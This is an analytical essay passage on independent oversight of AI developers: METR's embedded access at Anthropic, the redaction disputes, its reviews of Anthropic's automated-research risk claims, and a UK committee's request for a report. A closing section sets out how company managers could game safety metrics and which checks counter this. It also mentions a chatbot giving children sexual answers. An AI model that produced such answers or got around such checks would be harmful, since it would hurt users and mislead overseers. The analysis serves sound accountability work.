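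METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories that it describes as narrow and defined in advance. The examples in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) are customer data, confidential communications with lawyers, and information about how the models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into each category.

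METR is fairly independent financially. Anthropic doesn't pay it for this work, and METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use significant free access to the companies' models, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them, though a much weaker one than a fee would. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) mentions critics who still worry about conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation.

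METR had already shown that it would publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models automating research carried very little risk of catastrophe, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026).

In November METR reviewed a later version of the argument in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter for measuring a commitment because, when a rule applies only above a threshold, a company that decides it is still below it can comply without doing anything. An outsider who has seen the evidence can challenge that decision.

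The other November publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the access. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work, examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests.

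With a range that wide, readers would want to see the evidence, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so it may have started under older terms. Anthropic told METR that it intended the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

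Redactions haven't always been this heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains some of the difference, because data on how quickly a company is improving its models are more useful to a competitor than a description of its safeguards.

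Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, arguing that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

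Byrne's request is reasonable, because a committee can read a document in confidence without giving it to Google. Anthropic's worry about leaks is fair, but it has already trusted six outsiders with access to its internal tools. The real disagreement is therefore about who chooses the readers.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic opened its offices voluntarily, while a bank can't choose its regulator or withdraw from supervision when it likes. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Their cooperation continued, and by December the government was describing its AI Security Institute's relationship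 with Anthropic as strong. Still, the refusal shows that a company can grant access for one model and refuse it for the next.

Legislation could set the terms in advance. Rubio-Licht reported in September that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Congress had not passed it by early December.

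Giving evaluators access would not by itself oblige a company to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants shared standards of measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix problems, and clear responsibility for each part.

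METR's main published work at Anthropic concerns how fast the company is improving its models and how dangerous they are. An evaluator with the same access could also count waived mitigations and compare early release plans with final products. Companies normally keep some of this material private, but for an earlier assessment METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of one Anthropic team's internal review of the company's sabotage risk report. An evaluator could compare such documents with what the company later released.

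### How companies could game the measures

Once a board starts judging managers by these measures, some managers will look for ways to improve the figures without improving the products. Managers at the invented company could easily reclassify the ten unreviewed products as medium-risk, which would raise coverage from 80% to 100% because the 40 remaining high-risk launches had all been reviewed. They could then ask reviewers to withdraw the 15 waived requirements before anyone recorded them, which would cut the waiver rate from 25% to zero and raise completion from 75% to 100%.

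Even the measure of the commitment's own effect would improve, because the same 12 mitigations would now be 27% of 45 instead of 20% of 60. Every percentage would look better although no product had changed. An auditor should therefore publish the counts next to the percentages, because the count of mitigations would still be 12.

| Measure | A way to game it | A check that makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
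| Review coverage | Rate fewer products as high-risk, or hold very short reviews | Re-rate a random sample of all launches |
| Completion before launch | Require only easy mitigations | Record how serious each problem is and what reviewers first requested |
| Waiver rate | Call a waiver a "deferral", or withdraw the requirement | Count every request still open on launch day |
| Launches delayed or cancelled | Blame safety for an ordinary delay, or set a launch date that nobody expects to meet | Compare the delay with dated test results and engineering records |
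| Changes beyond law and product quality | Put a bad feature in the plan so that a review can remove it | Compare the plan with earlier products and with competitors' |

Honest staff can also produce some of these distortions. A reviewer with 20 products waiting may keep a meeting short for lack of time, and a product manager may believe that a new feature is low-risk. The checks work either way because they don't require proof that anyone meant to mislead.

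Some combinations of measures are much harder to game than any single measure. Coverage is more reliable when auditors also check a random sample of lower-rated products, because they might find a launch that was hidden from review. The waiver rate needs a log of the reviewers' original requests that product teams can't edit. With both, the invented company could no longer remove its ten missing reviews or its 15 waivers from the figures.

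Counts of delays are most useful with a record of the evidence that led to each one. If a company says it held a model back for six weeks because of a failed security test, the test should predate the decision and the released version should pass it. A delay that changes neither the product nor its safeguards may still have been useful, for example if further tests showed that the concern was mistaken, but otherwise it looks more like an attempt to appear responsible.

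The combination of evidence that is hardest to fake is internal records plus a test of the released product by someone the company didn't choose. Internal records alone can't establish that a product is safe, because a manager can relabel a waiver while the chatbot still gives children sexual answers. A product test can detect those answers, but it can't by itself explain why a product is safe. There is good reason to believe that the commitment changed the product if the records describe a mitigation, the plan from before the review lacked it, and an independent tester finds it working in the version that people use.

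Some of the remaining problems depend on who collects the figures. An internal audit team knows where to look but depends on the company for its pay, while an outside evaluator may miss a document that nobody mentions. A company could have the two separately check the same ten launches each year and report where they disagree. This would take some staff time, but in the invented example ten launches are only a fifth of the high-risk ones.
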